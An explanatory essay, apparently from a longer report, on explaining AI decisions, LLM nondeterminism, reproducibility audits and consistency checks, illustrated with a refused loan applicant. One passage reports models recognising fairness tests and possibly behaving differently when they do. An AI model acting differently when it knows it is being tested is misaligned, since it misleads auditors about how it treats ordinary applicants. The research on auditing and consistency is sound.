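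Our applicant can check the recorded figures against what she knows, but she can't judge whether the formula gives a missed payment the right weight, because she doesn't know how often people who have missed one repay their loans. If a letter replaces her figures with a polished paragraph about "affordability" and "credit history", she may feel better informed even though she has lost the details she could have checked.

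Changing the order of events may help more than improving the explanation. Spillner and colleagues describe a large study by Green and Chen in which people and an AI system performed better together when the people made their own decision first. They also describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that force people to think, including this one, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although participants liked them less. A lender could similarly show applicants their recorded data and ask for corrections before it makes a decision. Applicants would then check a recorded missed payment, for example, before reading an explanation that relies on it.

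### An unfavourable court ruling

In the experiments so far, participants acted as users of the system. UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, describes an experiment from the affected person's side. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked and another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third group no explanation.

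The participants answered on seven-point scales. Their confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and their emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation.

The release reports these large effects on trust but no test of whether participants could tell a correct ruling from an incorrect one. Courts may still treat the effects as evidence that explanations work. An explanation of how the AI works in general would presumably be the same for a correct ruling as for an incorrect one, so it cannot help anyone tell them apart. Yet it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as explaining the recommendation itself (0.93 points).

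Fewer appeals can be a good result if the people who give up had no case, but the total number of appeals doesn't show whether that is so. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 20 of whom it should have approved. Without an explanation, 60% of the wrongly refused and 60% of the rightly refused contest the decision. A reassuring letter reduces this to 45% of both groups. A more informative letter helps people recognise mistakes, so 80% of the wrongly refused contest the decision, but only 30% of the others do.

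| Letter | Wrong refusals contested (of 20) | Right refusals contested (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Reassuring | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Informative | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Both letters reduce the total, and the informative one reduces it more. But the reassuring letter leads three more people to leave a wrong refusal unchallenged, while the informative letter leads four fewer to do so. The lender cannot see this difference in an average intention to appeal. It would have to know which refusals were wrong and count challenges to correct and wrong refusals separately.

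Participants may still have had good reason to trust the court more. People have grounds to suspect a process they know nothing about, and a true account of a careful process is some evidence that its results are sound. But a court with a careless process could give the same account, and participants had no way to check it. Greater trust amounts to better assurance only if people would have trusted the decision less had it been wrong.

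Even accurate information about a system may not pass this test for an individual decision. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people a system's confidence brought their trust closer to the level the system deserved. It didn't improve their decisions, because they could not tell right outputs from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. If the lender told our applicant that her probability of repayment was 0.50, that would usefully warn her that the model was uncertain, but she still wouldn't know whether her file contained a stranger's missed payment.

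The court study also asked people what they would do in an imagined case. People who have lost a real case may care more about the result, and the cost and effort of an appeal may affect what they do. A better test would give people decisions based on their own details, put a known error in half of them, and record who finds the error and who contests the decision. Comparing general explanations, specific reasons and a plain copy of the recorded data would show which helped people act on a mistake.

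### Explanation as a sign of respect

Explaining decisions may be worthwhile even if people learn nothing from the explanations. Research on procedural justice examines how fair people consider the process behind a decision, separately from whether they like the result. On this view, an institution that explains its decisions treats people as deserving an answer. In the court study, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, according to UCD Smurfit School.

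Evidence from real courts suggests that people's experience of the process matters to them. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports on 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, which did not involve AI. Defendants who felt more fairly treated trusted judges more, viewed their outcomes more favourably and were less inclined to protest. After controlling for legal assistance, previous hearings and age, a one standard deviation increase in perceived fairness was associated with a half standard deviation increase in trust. Adding perceived fairness to the model raised the share of variation in trust that it explained from 7% to 31%.

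These are correlations, and some defendants may have judged the treatment fair because they already trusted judges or were pleased with the outcome. Experiments can address this by varying the process. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, but that offering a hearing and making decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. The experiments again measured perceived fairness, not whether the decisions were correct.

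Respect for the people affected is a good reason for institutions to explain their decisions, even decisions that nobody wants to contest. Respect also requires the explanation to be honest, since a lender that invents a considerate reason for a refusal is trying to manage the applicant's reaction rather than respecting her. But feeling respected is not evidence that the decision was right. A courteous loan officer may be working from the wrong file, and his courtesy may make the applicant less likely to ask him to check it.

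### What affected people ask for

When people discuss AI decisions from the viewpoint of those affected, they often want explanations for practical reasons. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants wanted to find incorrect data that had lowered a credit score, detect discrimination in job application screening, and learn how to improve their chances in future. One American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Some also saw explanations as a sign of respect, so people can have both practical and moral reasons for wanting them.

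Some participants didn't always want an explanation. They gave reasons why one might be unnecessary, such as that the person wouldn't understand it, that it would come at a bad time, or that she already trusted the system. An operator could send a short reason first and provide the full record on request. It shouldn't treat a lack of requests as proof that the short reason was enough, because someone who doesn't know her file contains an error has no particular reason to ask for the full record.

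A system's purpose may matter as much to the person affected as how it works. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that someone deciding whether and how to contest a decision needs to know not only how the model processes and weighs its inputs, but also what the system is for and how and why the operator uses it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the loan example supports it. The formula estimates the probability of repayment, while the lender chose the threshold of 0.60 based on how much risk to accept. If our applicant knew about that choice, she could ask why the lender refuses people it considers as likely to repay as not. Details about her income, loan and missed payment would not answer that question, because it concerns the lender's policy.

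## Running the same case again

The lender's formula gives our applicant a probability of 0.50 on every run, even if the missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else. Rerunning it can't reveal that mistake, because every run uses the same record.

Language models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) put each question in a general-knowledge test to a model ten times, and counted the model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers were the same. Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99% of the questions and consistently wrong on 29%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 98% and 18%.

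Companies nevertheless market repeatability as a reason for trust. UL Solutions' *AI Algorithm Reproducibility Program* offers manufacturers an independent check that an algorithm keeps delivering its specified results, and a mark meant to give consumers confidence in the brand's claims. The assessment also covers the data and the choice of performance measures, but a consumer who sees only the mark can't tell what the algorithm got right.

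### Why a language model's answers vary

Suppose again that the lender has replaced its formula with a language model. For each step of its answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. It usually picks at random, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours the likelier tokens:

chance of picking token i = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

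Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.55 and "approve" 0.45. At a temperature of 1, the applicant gets the loan on 45% of runs, and at 0.5 on about 40%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so she is always refused. The lender may not be able to choose zero, because some reasoning models don't accept that setting, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing models' grammar and translation.

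Even at a temperature of zero, the same application can produce different texts, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a common 16-bit format stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

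Such small errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model chose "know" over "have" in one run, with probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, and "have" over "know" in another, with 46.65% and 46.64%. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts can then become very different.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) attributes the changing order of additions to changes in batch size. A batch is the group of requests from different users that a server processes together. The programs that run on the server's graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, divide up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. Our applicant's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was when the lender sent her file, even though no information passes from one user's request to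 another's. The paper disputes the popular explanation that the order changes because a GPU does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. It points out that a GPU can repeat the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result.

The type of GPU can also change the result. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test calculations on three types of Nvidia GPU. With standard kernels and 32-bit arithmetic, none of the seven gave identical results on all three, because the software chose different kernels for different GPUs. The differences were about 10,000 times smaller than typical 16-bit rounding errors, so they would rarely change a token.

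The model itself may change without the lender noticing. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that a provider can replace a model with a new version and keep the old name. OpenAI warns users that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes.

Finally, the model may receive text that the lender never wrote. Many providers add the current date to the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with each date in 2024. The correct answers did not depend on the date, but accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points for multiple-choice questions and 14 for mathematics. No date was consistently better than the others.

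They conclude that the date matters more than batch size or hardware. The gap between the best and worst dates in a whole year exaggerates the difference, though, because extremes move further apart as one tries more dates. The typical spread for one model, as a percentage of its average accuracy, was 0.78% for the date, 0.61% for batch size and 0.48% for GPU type.

### Making a server repeat itself

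Thinking Machines Lab solves this with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. It had to rewrite normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention was the hardest. Ordinary kernels divide a long sum into however many parts will keep the GPU busy, and that number changes with the load. The new kernels fix the size of the parts instead, so a sum of 1,000 elements, for example, would always be split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

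To test the kernels, the company asked a large Qwen model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

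Making the software deterministic slows it down. A smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. This was early code that nobody had optimised much. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how other developers have since built on it in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

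These kernels make results repeatable on one type of GPU but not across types. Cooper and colleagues extended the idea with kernels whose order of additions depends only on the dimensions of the calculation. All seven of their test calculations gave identical results on all three GPUs. Their kernels handle most of a model's arithmetic but leave out attention and some other steps, whose results could still differ between machines. An auditor with different hardware from the lender's therefore can't yet be sure of getting the same text.

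### How much answers vary in practice

Yuan and colleagues measured the variation at a temperature of zero by running four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points. The competition is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems.

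| Model | Competition, 16-bit | Competition, 32-bit | 500 maths problems, 16-bit | 500 maths problems, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The top two models reason at length before they answer, which gives small errors more chances to change a token. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation but needs more memory and time.

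In 2025, Atil and colleagues tested five models on eight tasks, including with settings that should have made the models deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, as *PromptResponse* (2026) reports. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found much steadier results when it examined whether a small Llama model refused or complied with requests. Single runs agreed with the overall verdict from five runs 98.7% of the time at a temperature of zero, and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1. A choice between refusing and complying leaves less room for variation than a long mathematical solution, and a loan decision is probably more like that choice if the model doesn't reason at length first.

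Accuracy can also stay almost the same from run to run while individual answers change. In the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama 3 8B averaged 59% accuracy over ten runs at a temperature of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, but it was consistent on only 53% of the questions. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out. A lender therefore can't tell from a model's stable test scores whether the model would give our applicant the same decision twice.

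Runs are most likely to differ where no token is close to certain. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 differed noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. They suggest that the probabilities recorded in a single run may be enough to estimate how easily an answer could change. This would be simple for a model that replies with one word. It would be harder for a model that reasons first, because "refuse" may have a probability of nearly 1 by the time the model writes its decision, even if another token earlier in the reasoning was almost as probable as the one chosen and could have led it to approve the loan.

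### Identical text and identical decisions

The applicant probably doesn't mind whether a second letter would have used the same words. For this reason, Atil and colleagues measured agreement between whole texts separately from agreement between the answers they extracted from those texts. Joshi and colleagues make a finer distinction between three kinds of stability:

- Bitwise determinism: every run gives exactly the same output.
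- Distributional reproducibility: single outputs may differ, but each possible result keeps appearing at the same rate.
- Semantic stability: the wording may change, but the meaning or the result of the task doesn't.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, give a definition that an operator could apply. Before running the model, the operator decides which properties of an output matter to the rest of the process. If π(y) stands for those properties of an output y, two outputs are equivalent when

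π(y) = π(y′)

If π covers only approval or refusal, any two refusals count as the same. But the reason given might be the size of the loan in one letter and the missed payment in the other, and the applicant would respond to them differently. She would want π to include the main reasons, the figures the model relied on and any alternative offer. The lender chooses π, just as AI Verify lets the lender set the accepted limits for its own repeatability check, so a claim of "consistent results" means little without a list of the properties compared.

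### What repeat runs prove

Suppose the lender runs her application five times at a temperature above zero and gets five refusals. Let p be the rate at which this set-up would approve her. The chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical results | 95% upper bound on the rate of the other result |
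|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Five refusals are therefore compatible with a model that approves her almost half the time, because such a model would still refuse her every time in about one in 20 sets of five runs. That rate is an upper bound rather than an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. For the formula it is zero, as anyone can see by reading it, without rerunning the case.

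One approval would prove that the model doesn't always refuse her. If it approved her in 3 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for her approval rate would be about 3% to 38%. These figures are valid only if the lender reports every run. Otherwise it could keep running the model until it had five refusals and leave out the approvals.

The reruns also have to use her own application. If the lender reran 59 different people's applications once each and no decision changed, it would have good evidence that decisions rarely change on average, but she might still be one of the few borderline applicants whose decisions do change.

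The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. Some online services may store an answer and return it when the same question comes in again, so 59 identical answers could come from a single run. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly for this reason. Extra runs also add nothing on a server with batch-invariant kernels and a temperature of zero, because that set-up will always repeat its first answer.

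The original decision may also have been made under conditions that no longer hold. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 twice a day for a week at a temperature of zero. The two scores on each dataset were identical within each day but differed by up to 4 percentage points between days. A lender that ran our applicant's file 59 times in one afternoon could therefore get a refusal every time and still not know what the model would decide the next day. Spreading the runs across different dates, at both busy and quiet times, would be more informative, although the bound would then apply to that mixture of conditions rather than to the day of her refusal.

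### Reproducing a decision from outside

An outside expert who wants to reproduce the refusal needs much more than the applicant's form and the name of the model:

- the exact version of the model;
- everything the model received, including the system prompt, the date and any documents that software retrieved for it;
- the settings, such as the temperature, the number format and the seed (the starting value for the random choices), together with the software and hardware;
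- a log of the output and of what the lender did with it.

A missing detail can lead the expert to blame the wrong cause. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight used different prompts. In some tests, up to 37.6% of the prompts therefore appeared to give different results on different GPUs, when they would have given the same results with a fixed date.

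Running the same case again is hard even in research, where people want others to check their work. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, looked at 85 articles about experiments with language models. They tried to reproduce 18 that used OpenAI's models and seemed to provide the necessary code and data. Only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results, although two seemed to do so partially. Most attempts therefore failed because of poor records, before variation in the models could matter. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the outputs of a "pinned" version, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has clearly shown how far this holds in practice.

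A good log is useful even if nobody can reproduce the text exactly. Mandl and colleagues argue that a process is traceable if the records show how a result came about and why the operator accepted it. If the applicant only wants to check her recorded data, she doesn't need a rerun.

### Proving which model ran

A lender might claim to use a model that it has tested carefully but actually use a cheaper one. An auditor can look for this by replay, which means running the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the outputs. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a preprint from a technology company, describes this method and three others:

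- Trusted hardware. A special chip vouches for the program that ran on it, but most online language models don't run on such chips.
- Private replay. The operator uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that the outputs match. Nobody else has to see the application.
- Proof of the whole calculation. The operator proves that a particular program produced the output, and the auditor can check the proof without running the model. Each proof takes about two minutes to produce.

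The bound from the previous table also applies to replay. If the lender's system matches the declared model on 200 independently chosen test cases, the auditor can be 99% confident that the two differ on no more than 2.3% of similar cases.

However, replay works poorly for models whose outputs vary a lot. Zhou compared repeated outputs from nine models, using a score on which identical texts get 1. The averages ranged from 0.987 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Zhou sets a pass mark of 0.98 for computer code but only 0.10 for ordinary prose. The average score between different providers' models is 0.114, which is slightly above the prose mark, not well below it as Zhou states, so a letter from the wrong model could easily pass. Zhou's full test adds three other measures of similarity, which should help. Comparing only the decisions would avoid the problem of wording, but a matching refusal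 is weak evidence of which model ran, since many models would refuse our applicant.

The records need protection too. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. Zhou's design links each record to the one before it by a hash, which would expose later alterations. A lender could also print the hash of the applicant's record in her refusal letter. If the lender later produced an altered record, she could show that its hash didn't match the one in her letter.

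Such proof covers only the step from the recorded input to the output. A lender could prove that its approved model processed an applicant's file even if the file wrongly included a stranger's missed payment. The proof also wouldn't show that the model weighs missed payments properly or that the loan officer followed its recommendation.

A further gap arises when several models work in sequence. Suppose one model summarises the applicant's bank statements and another makes the decision from that summary. Zhou shows that if nobody can verify the summary, verifying the decision establishes only that the second model processed the summary correctly. An auditor should therefore start with the original documents.

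### Should the lender force one answer?

Joshi and colleagues object to making language models deterministic. They argue that a model's real output is a range of possible texts, each with a probability, and that always showing the most likely one hides the rest. In their view, tests based on a single deterministic answer therefore underestimate rare but dangerous outputs.

The applicant has a similar reason to object. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.55 and "approve" 0.45, a deterministic server will refuse her every time. After 59 runs, the lender could state with 95% confidence that the approval rate is below 5%. That would be true of the lender's set-up, but she would surely want to know that the model came close to approving her.

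An auditor could reply that errors are hard to trace without determinism. Suppose the lender removes the stranger's missed payment from her file, runs the model again and gets an approval. If the system is deterministic and nothing else changed, the correction must have caused the approval, but if the system approves her 45% of the time anyway, the approval might be luck. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about software testing, where developers need identical outputs to distinguish a real change in behaviour from noise. They add that organisations in finance, healthcare and law must be able to replay a model's exact response for an audit. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that bitwise determinism is extremely valuable for debugging and some audits.

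The lender can largely satisfy both. Software generates its random choices from a seed, so the same seed should give the same answer each time on a server that removes the other sources of variation. The lender could run her application with 100 different seeds and record each seed and its result. She would learn that she was approved in, say, 45 of the runs, and an auditor could replay any run. If the model gives its decision as a single word, the probabilities recorded in one run would provide the same information.

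That 45% would show only how much the model's decisions on her application varied between runs, not her chance of repaying the loan, which the formula put at 50%. It would not justify deciding at random, because two people with identical applications could then get different results. Pinhanez and colleagues point out that in many countries, giving customers different answers to identical questions can count as deception or discrimination. The lender could instead send closely divided cases to a loan officer, with the applicant's recorded data and the number of runs for and against approval.

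## Consistency across wordings, linked questions and models

Running one file through a language model 100 times shows how much its decisions vary on that exact text. But our applicant could have given the same facts in other words, or mentioned the missed payment before her income. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models on ranking genes and found that a prompt could give very stable results over repeated runs, while another prompt with nearly the same meaning gave different results.

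A consistency check tests whether a system's outputs agree across cases that it ought to treat alike, or that logic ties together. An auditor can:

- reword or reorder an application without changing its substance;
- swap a detail that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's name;
- ask linked questions, such as how likely she is to repay and how likely she is not to.

The auditor doesn't need to know the right answer for any of these consistency checks. This is useful with loans, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

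Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for AI systems whose answers people can't mark, perhaps because the systems are better at the task than any person. Their general rule is

if P(x₁, x₂, …), then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the system, P is a relation between its inputs, and Q is a relation that must hold between the correct outputs whenever P holds between the inputs. For two wordings of one application, P means that both state the same facts, and Q means that both get the same decision. If P holds but the system's outputs don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

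Even very strong systems can be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human, and rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions.

### How many decisions must be wrong

Suppose an auditor writes two versions of each of 100 applications, and the lender's system decides 12 of the pairs inconsistently. If the two versions in a pair share one right answer, yes or no, then exactly one of the two decisions is wrong whenever they differ. At least 12 of the 200 decisions are therefore wrong, or 6%. In general,

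error rate = D/2 + B

D is the share of pairs with different decisions, and B is the share of pairs where the two decisions agree but are both wrong. The check measures D but not B. In the example, B could be anything from 0 to 88%, so the error rate could be anything from 6% to 94%. Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee correct decisions, since a system that refuses everybody gives the same decision for both members of every pair.

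If there are more than two possible decisions, both members of a pair can be wrong, but D/2 is still a valid minimum. The bound also holds whatever caused the disagreement, because a decision that is wrong because of run-to-run variation is still wrong. However, an auditor who wants to attribute the disagreement to the wording also has to run identical texts twice and measure how often the decisions differ.

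A lender could object that close cases have no single right answer because its policy leaves room for judgement. The bound would then fail, and the disagreement would show that the decision was arbitrary rather than wrong, which might be little comfort to an applicant who was refused a loan because of her wording.

### Rewording and reordering

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested the effect of rewording US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. The models were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. At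 least one decision in each differing pair must be wrong, so at least 1.3% to 3.2% of the decisions about money were wrong.

These percentages look small partly because the systems seldom awarded money. One system awarded it in only about 9% of cases, so most pairs would have agreed on no money even if the complaint had little effect on the decision. Decisions could differ much more often at a lender that approves about half its applicants.

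The calculation also assumes that the rewriting preserved the facts. Two other language models checked rewrites for changes that could affect the remedy, and flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of those they checked. Decisions still varied among the rewrites that neither model had flagged, so changed facts don't explain all of the disagreement.

Rewording a case can change its facts in ways that are easy to miss. In one pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, the model refused a casually worded request for $73,937 for a holiday and approved a formal rewrite. The applicant wanted to relax and have a great time in the casual version, but wanted a "much-needed vacation" for "my family and me" in the formal one. The added family probably has little bearing on repayment, but it means the applications differed in facts as well as wording.

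Gemma 3 12B approved applications in flawless English 3.5 percentage points more often than the same applications with mistakes in the English, but its reasoning almost never mentioned the applicant's English.

Some models handle rewording well. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded parts of clinical cases and compared three leading models' decisions with those they usually made on the original text. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions changed, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many more changed when the study reversed the ethical meaning of a case, so the models were not ignoring the text. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found in a loan approval test that two Gemma models' decisions depended much more on the applicant's profile than on the wording of the prompt, while other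 models did worse.

The choice of rewordings strongly affects the result of a consistency test. Fluri and colleagues trained a model to predict from the facts of a case whether a court would find a human rights violation. When they reworded one fact at random, the prediction changed only if the model had been nearly undecided. When they reworded the fact the model treated as most important, half of its "no violation" predictions changed. An operator that tests only random rewordings may therefore report a low disagreement rate for a system with serious weaknesses.

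The order of the options can affect a model's answer as much as the wording. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gave several decision models questions with two possible answers, then swapped the answers. On one question, a model called Laya chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people", so it was apparently choosing by letter. Another model, Jev, changed only 1% of its answers, but it almost always declined to choose either group, so it had few choices to change.

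In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models rank sets of four candidates. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to the effect of any racial group they tested. An operator can easily counter this by running the model with the candidates in several orders and sending cases with conflicting results to a person.

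### Swapping details that ought not to matter

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including lending, hiring and healthcare. Each case had two versions, which differed in either the name or other signs of a person's identity, the prestige of a source, or the phrasing of a fact. The table shows how often the decision changed, averaged over 11 models.

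| What changed | All ten fields | Investment recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Name or other sign of identity | 2.2% | no more than 4.7% |
| Prestige of the source | 5.8% | 22.6% |
| Phrasing | 5.0% | 20.4% |

About 5% of decisions also changed when Basu and Chakraborty altered only punctuation or replaced a single word with a synonym, so the averages in the middle column are not evidence of bias by themselves. The large effects for investment recommendations are well above that rate, although each figure comes from only about 110 pairs.

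Only some of these swaps satisfy the assumption that there is one right answer. In one pair, the same company figures came with a recommendation from either a top JP Morgan analyst or a small investor's blog. A careful investor might trust the analyst more, so two different decisions could both be right. But "95% of patients survived" and "5% of patients died" report the same fact. If all the phrasing swaps kept the facts the same in this way, at least 10% of the investment recommendations in those pairs were wrong.

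The auditor has to decide which details should not matter, and people will disagree about some of them. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), information about being a caregiver changed GPT-5-mini's choice between two patients 81% of the time, and information about wealth changed it 64% of the time. A patient's sex had almost no effect across the four models tested. A hospital might defend giving priority to caregivers, but it would find priority based on wealth much harder to defend.

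Researchers have studied names the most, and the recent results are fairly reassuring about group averages. Vohra and Ravikiran sent the five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups. In hiring, the gap in the rate of positive decisions was 0.2 percentage points. The test could have missed smaller differences, particularly in the lending and emergency rankings, where it was less sensitive.

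A group average can also hide changes to individual decisions. Suppose a system reviews 1,000 pairs and approves 30 people only under one name and another 30 only under the other. The gap between the groups is zero, yet 6% of the pairs get conflicting decisions and at least 3% of the decisions are wrong. Priest found this pattern with writing styles. The gaps between groups never exceeded 0.5 percentage points, but individual decisions changed several times as often.

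Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time without prompting. The models also judged the candidates equal in every such comparison. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may have resulted from the identical content rather than an attempt to look fair. Either way, a perfect score on an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model treats ordinary applications, which are rarely identical.

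Testing only the final decision can also miss the stage where an effect starts. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models and found that changing the applicant's name mostly affected the evaluative language around the facts. Those differences made later hiring decisions less stable. An auditor should therefore change the name in the original application.

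### Attempts to make decisions more consistent

An operator could have the language model extract the facts and leave the decision to fixed rules, as suggested earlier for the loan formula. Basu and Chakraborty tried this with nine models, and the median reduction in the share of decisions that changed was 49%. For Kimi-K2.5, the share fell from 5.5% to zero, but for GPT-5.2 it rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model extracted the facts inconsistently. Fixed rules can't correct an income that the model read as 40 in one version and 35 in the other.

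Priest instead had a language model rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between social classes by 87%. However, it reversed two of the gaps for another system, and two wordings of one person's complaint were as likely as before to get different results. An operator could therefore truthfully report that it had nearly eliminated a group difference without having made individual decisions more stable.

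### Questions that logic ties together

Linked questions can expose errors even when they need not have the same answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 US suspects, then altered the criminal records to make them clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one, so at least one of the two decisions must be wrong. An auditor could look for the same fault in a lending system by adding a second missed payment to refused applications and checking whether any are then approved.

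*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten such rules for systems that give probabilities. The table applies four of them to a loan. The percentages show how often forecasts by OpenAI's o1-mini (2024) broke each rule. Those forecasts answered questions about future events, taken from prediction markets and news stories.

| Rule | Example for a loan | Market questions | News questions |
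|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | She repays; she doesn't repay | 58% | 52% |
| Two wordings get the same probability | She repays; she pays the money back | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no likelier than something it requires | She makes every payment; she makes the first payment | 27% | 18% |
| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | She keeps her job (A); she repays (B) | 41% | 66% |

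Probabilities are never perfectly consistent, so Paleka and colleagues needed a way to measure how serious a violation was. They treated the probabilities as prices for bets. If a model gives a 50% chance that an applicant will repay and a 60% chance that she won't, somebody could sell it a one-dollar bet on each outcome for a total of $1.10, and would only ever have to pay out $1. The size of the guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. With a particular type of automated market, the formula for an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q is

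V = −2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 give a V of about 0.01, the table's threshold for a violation. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the required total of 1 by ten percentage points, but their V is about 0.057. V is higher for the same error near certainty, where small differences in probability matter more.

Linked comparisons can also reveal errors in ranking systems. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) discusses models that compare people two at a time to set priorities for emergency housing or medical care. If a model puts Ann before Ben, Ben before Cal, and Cal before Ann, no ranking can satisfy all three comparisons, so at least one of them is wrong.

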